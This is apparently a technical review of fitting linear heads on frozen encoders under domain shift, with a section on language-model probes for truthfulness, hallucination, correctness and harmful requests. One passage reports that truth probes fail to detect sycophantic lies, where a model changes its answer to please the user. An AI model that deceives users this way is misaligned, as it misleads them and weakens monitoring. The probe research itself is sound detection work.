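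Tomihari and Sato warn that a large head can make the model overconfident. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, expected calibration error was about 22% for LP-FT and 21% for fine-tuning, so the head's size made little difference to this error. Temperature scaling lowered both to about 5% on data like the source data, but in the blood-cell study, a temperature chosen on source data barely helped on new scanners.

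### Adapters and partial updates

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues provide the widest comparison of partial updates with a frozen encoder. All the methods below use the same CLIP vision transformer. LoRA and random masking, which updates a fixed random subset of the original weights, each train about 10% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. The DomainNet column shows OOD accuracy averaged over four choices of source domain. The iWildCam columns show macro F1. All figures are in percent.

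| Method | ImageNet | Four ImageNet variants | DomainNet, new styles | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot head | 68.2 | 59.1 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Linear probing | 77.0 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 31.6 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| LP-FT | not tested | not tested | 60.0 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| LoRA | 83.7 | 59.9 | 69.0 | 49.7 | 35.9 |
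| Random masking | 83.2 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 47.9 | 35.2 |

The two partial methods, LoRA and random masking, beat the fitted head on a frozen encoder in every column. LP-FT did worse than either, and on DomainNet it scored 2.4 points below the frozen encoder. The DomainNet result differs from that of Kumar and colleagues, who used a CLIP ResNet-50 and a smaller, cleaned version of the dataset with 40 classes. The untouched zero-shot head beat both partial methods on DomainNet, so it is worth including in the comparison when a text encoder is available.

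A weaker encoder also leaves more to gain from unfreezing. With DINO, an older encoder trained without captions, LP-FT raised OOD accuracy from 38.4% to 50.3% when trained on photographs and from 45.4% to 51.6% when trained on sketches. LoRA, starting from a fitted head, reached 49.8% and 52.0%.

Training few parameters does not make an update safe. Zhou and colleagues applied LoRA to three encoders using fakes from a single generator, then tested them on Chameleon, a collection of realistic images from the internet. Accuracies are in percent:

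| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | 93.0 | 81.7 | 88.0 |
| PE | 95.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 |
| DINOv3 | 91.4 | 80.3 | 71.8 |

They attribute the losses to overfitting to that one generator's artefacts. Adapters also did badly on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, where Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 58.5% for LoRA and 63.6% for full fine-tuning.

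Another option, surgical fine-tuning, is to update only selected whole layers. *LARGO* (2025) says this improves out-of-distribution performance, and notes that parameter-efficient methods often overlook distribution shift.

### A sequence for unfreezing

Unfreezing requires labelled examples from at least one held-out domain, because source accuracy can keep rising while accuracy elsewhere falls. The final test should use yet another domain. A cautious sequence is:

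1. Fit a head on the frozen encoder and record its accuracy on the source and on each held-out domain.
2. Starting from that head, train a small part of the encoder, such as its last block or a low-rank addition. Use a learning rate at least ten times lower than for ordinary fine-tuning, and keep any batch-normalisation layers fixed.
3. Measure held-out accuracy several times during training and keep the best version, including the frozen one.
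4. Unfreeze more layers only if the previous step helped on the held-out domains. Stop when they get worse.

Unfreezing the encoder gradually is a matter of judgement, since the experiments above did not compare it with unfreezing everything at once. Its advantage is that it shows which step caused a loss of accuracy.

The clearest sign that fine-tuning has gone too far is held-out accuracy below that of the frozen encoder. Another is high training accuracy with poor accuracy on new source examples. In the DomainNet experiment by Trivedi and colleagues, plain fine-tuning fitted the training sketches well but scored 76% on new ones, compared with 89% for the frozen encoder. If target labels are available, one can also use them to fit oracle heads before and after unfreezing. Lower accuracy afterwards means the encoder has lost useful information.

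Feature movement is a weaker warning. Trivedi and colleagues measured it by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between examples before and after training and equals 1 if their pattern is unchanged. With LP-FT, CKA stayed above 0.9 on DomainNet and Living-17 but fell to 0.79 on CIFAR-10, where OOD accuracy still improved, so no single CKA threshold suits every task.

Unlabelled target examples are also useful for measuring how much fine-tuning changes the features. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning shifted the features of OOD examples by 6.54 and those of ID examples by 3.75, whereas in the linear theory the ID features shift more. Checking source features alone would have missed the larger change.

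Interpolating a fine-tuned CLIP model's weights with the zero-shot model's, as in WiSE-FT, may recover OOD accuracy lost during fine-tuning. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered the average on three shifted sets from 62.6% to 60.4%. WiSE-FT reached 82.5% on ImageNet and averaged 66.6% on the shifted sets.

With few labels, the second stage of LP-FT can overfit. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, argue that LP-FT suits larger training sets, and Kumar and colleagues did use sets of about 20,000 to over a million images. Xu and colleagues therefore add a third stage, which freezes the tuned encoder and fits a small, well-regularised classifier on randomly altered copies of its features. They report gains of over 20% on standard image datasets when labels are scarce. Those datasets test accuracy on new images of the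 same kind, so the benefit under domain shift is still uncertain.

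## Linear heads on language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a feature vector for every token at every layer. A linear head needs a single vector z, so one has to choose a layer and either use one token's vector or average the vectors of several tokens. Fitting the head then works as it does for images.

The label can describe either the text or the model's own answer to a question. In text classification, a film review is positive or negative whichever model processes it. In correctness prediction, the same question can have different labels for different models, so one has to run the model, grade its answers and record the features from the same run. The truth of a statement such as "Paris is in France" is a property of the text, although papers on truthfulness often discuss it together with the correctness of answers.

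### Choosing the token and layer

Most language models process text from left to right, so a token's features depend only on the text up to that token. Text classifiers therefore often use the last token's features, which depend on the whole text. In correctness prediction, the features of the question's last token can indicate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but they cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

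The usual measure for correctness probes is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means that wrong answers almost always score higher than correct ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether a threshold is well placed.

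Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, fitted linear probes at different tokens and used validation data to choose the layer for each. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", their exact answer token is the last token of "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC on new questions from the dataset used for fitting. TriviaQA is a large set of trivia questions.

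| Token | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| End of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Finding the exact answer in a long response takes an extra step, for which they used a language model.

Middle or somewhat later layers usually work best. As in vision models, choosing a layer by source accuracy can select one that fails on other domains. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*) fitted probes in a 32-layer Llama model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of this kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC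 near 0. A probe that only detected whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, because a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. Probes from the middle layers ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

A head should be used with the same prompt it was fitted with. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions of the fitted probes changed considerably, and probes fitted without the question often did worse on features computed with it.

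### Classifying text from a new domain

In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained sentiment classifiers on about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews and tested them on film reviews and financial news. They froze the encoders, but the head was a small network with about 6.3 million parameters, so the results may not carry over exactly to linear heads. The encoders included FinBERT, which has extra pretraining on financial text, and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a general text encoder.

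They compared ordinary training with three additional losses:

- **DANN** (domain-adversarial training) pushes the head's internal features to hide which domain a text comes from.
- **MMD** (maximum mean discrepancy) penalises the distance between the source and target distributions of those features.
- **Supervised contrastive loss** pulls together source texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.

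On film reviews, ordinary training already gave a macro F1 of 0.86 to 0.93. No combination of losses improved on it by more than 0.003, and the largest drop was 0.028. On financial news, macro F1 varied far more:

| Added losses | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
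| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

Adaptation helped the smallest encoder most and the 4B encoder somewhat, but made no clear difference to the 8B encoder. DANN harmed FinBERT. Tran and colleagues suggest that DANN made the head suppress the financial features FinBERT learned in its extra pretraining. If so, matching the domains would help when the encoder does not cover the target domain and could do harm when it does.

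The evidence for this rule is thin. The financial test set has only 93 sentences, so DANN's effect on FinBERT amounts to about ten sentences. Only the 8B results average several runs, and adaptation used the test sentences themselves as its unlabelled target texts. A head that gave every sentence the same label would score 0.28 or 0.38, depending on the label, so the smallest encoder's 0.309 may reflect a misplaced threshold more than poor features. Training order also mattered. With all three losses, the 8B encoder scored 0.944 when the head adapted to film reviews first and 0.428 when it adapted directly to financial news.

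In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted true linear heads on XSTest to detect harmful requests. XSTest has 450 prompts, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". For four models, AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on types of XSTest prompt left out of the fitting, but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, a separate collection. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

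A frozen model can also check text that other models wrote. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect hallucinations (false or unsupported claims) from the features of four frozen observer models. After training on the RAGTruth dataset, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in HaluEval, a different dataset, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so training on the same type of task was not enough for a high AUROC on the new dataset.

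### Correctness probes on new datasets

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measured how much AUROC correctness probes lose when moved between datasets. They tested five language models on five datasets, covering trivia, multi-step questions, medicine, fact-checking and mathematics. Logistic regression on hidden states (the model's features) had an average AUROC of 0.868 on the dataset used for fitting and lost 0.299 on other datasets.

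They compared this with a probe on the model's attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are parts of the network and unrelated to linear heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights p_j to that token and the earlier ones. The weights sum to one and determine how much information the head takes from each. Ostmeier and colleagues compute

1 − Σ_j p_j²

and average it over tokens. The value is 0 if one token has all the weight and 0.9 if ten tokens share it equally, so it increases with the entropy, or spread, of the attention. They expected wider attention when training had not firmly established the associations behind an answer, and so predicted in advance that higher values would mean more errors.

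Logistic regression on these values had an AUROC of 0.867 on the dataset used for fitting and 0.131 lower on other datasets. On those other datasets, it was only 0.001 better than a plain average over all the attention heads, which needs no training and scored 0.736 overall. The improvement from fitting the weights was therefore specific to the source dataset.

The untrained average scored 0.536 on Llama 3.1 8B, close to chance, so it does not work for every model. The hidden-state probe used the final layer, and a middle layer might have lost less. The paper gives this probe's score on new datasets as 0.739 in the main text but 0.62 in an appendix, and the lower value fits the reported loss better.

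In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) found a more durable probe for a narrower task. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words and adds 64 random tokens as a distraction. The model must output the action paired with one of the nouns. A linear probe on the hidden state predicts the same action, and it was sometimes right when the model was wrong. To detect errors, the researchers compare the probe's answer with the model's. The score is the probe's confidence if the answers match and the negative of that confidence if they differ.

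They then kept the probe fixed and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. Across six models and these three shifts, the score's AUROC was on average 0.100 higher than the AUROC of the model's own confidence (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). Without a shift, the average lead was 0.120. With two shifts at once, it was about 0.07, and for one model, OLMoE, it was negative.

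The 0.100 is a lead over the model's confidence, which may have become less accurate under the shift, whereas the 0.299 is a loss in the probe's own AUROC. Ravulapalli and colleagues also kept the task the same, while Ostmeier and colleagues moved probes between tasks as different as trivia and mathematics. The lead depended on comparing answers, because the probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's in the original test.

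### Shortcuts in the training data

Some correctness probes fail on new data because they never learned to recognise errors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regression on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. The probe's AUROC was 0.795 on RAGTruth but 0.514 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

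RAGTruth mixes three tasks. In one of them, writing text from structured data, 86% of the responses contain hallucinations, compared with about half in the other two. A rule that flagged every response to this task and no others scored 0.712 without examining the responses. The structured data are in JSON, which a linear probe could detect perfectly. Within each task, the correctness probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69. The JSON format played the same role as the hospital signal in the earlier tissue-slide example.

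In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and had the probe predict whether that word fits. A correct answer followed by "True" and a wrong one followed by "False" are both positive examples. With equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the length or style of an answer nor the added word predicts the label.

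They trained on TriviaQA and tested on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Averaging their results over three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters gives these AUROCs:

| Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary labels | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Small network, balanced labels | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Linear head, balanced labels | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

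The balanced labels gave better transfer in five of the six combinations of model and new dataset. The two versions also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the transferable signal. However, their labels put a linear head at a disadvantage. Suppose one feature c is +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and another feature t is +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label is the sign of c × t, which no linear function of c and t can reproduce. A linear head can succeed only if the language model has already computed whether c and t match. The gap between the last two rows therefore does not show that linear heads would do worse with ordinary labels.

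### Transfer between tasks

Even without an obvious shortcut, the new task has to resemble the old one for a probe to transfer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used only the features at the last token of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Their probe is the difference between the mean features of correctly and wrongly answered TriviaQA questions. It also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where its AUROC was 4 to 22 points higher than that of the best baseline. Training on 160 questions was enough for robust results. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the probe stayed near chance however much TriviaQA data they used.

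One baseline classified question embeddings from a separate text encoder. It was slightly better on TriviaQA but worse on the other factual datasets. It could learn which questions tend to be hard but had no access to the state of the model that would answer them.

Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transferred only between tasks needing similar skills, such as recalling facts. Even a small change in the task can make a probe fail. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, which a model can check without counting. On statements about five cities, its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe fitted on five-city statements reached 0.82. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that even linear probes trained on two datasets did not transfer robustly to a third, and neither did probes trained together with part of the prompt.

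A single linear head can work across domains even when heads trained on one domain transfer poorly to another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fitted linear probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes transferred well between true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. A shared direction existed, but data from one domain had not been enough to find it, which is the difference between separability and linear transferability.

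Ying and colleagues then compared the weights w_A of a source probe with the weights w_B of a probe fitted on the target:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target features. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. It explained 98% of the variation in target AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights, which also counts directions in which the features barely vary. The close fit is unsurprising, since the target probes were nearly perfect and any probe that ranks examples the same way must also do well. Computing w_B requires target labels, so the measure cannot replace a test on the target.

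### Moving a probe to another model

Tsatsos also tested a change of model rather than of data domain. He took the probes for harmful requests that were fitted on four base models and applied them, without refitting, to an instruction-tuned version of each model and to a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from its stronger R1 model. On XSTest, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 for the instruction-tuned ones.

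The probes kept working although distillation had rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 30 to 35 degrees. In a simple model where each class forms a round cluster of features, a fixed probe would keep 82 to 86% of the separation between the classes after such a rotation, but the measured share was 88 to 98%. A linear head's score changes only when features move along its weight vector, so part of the rotation probably lay in directions that did not affect the scores.

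Probes transfer less easily between unrelated models. *CHORD* (2026) reports that three kinds of hallucination detector fell to near-chance AUROC when moved between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models with the same number of features. Separately trained models can represent the same information in different coordinates, and a weight vector fitted in one set of coordinates has no particular meaning in another. A distilled model starts from the base model's weights, which plausibly keeps its coordinates similar to the base model's.

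Even when AUROC is stable between related models, the old threshold may not be safe to reuse. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones.
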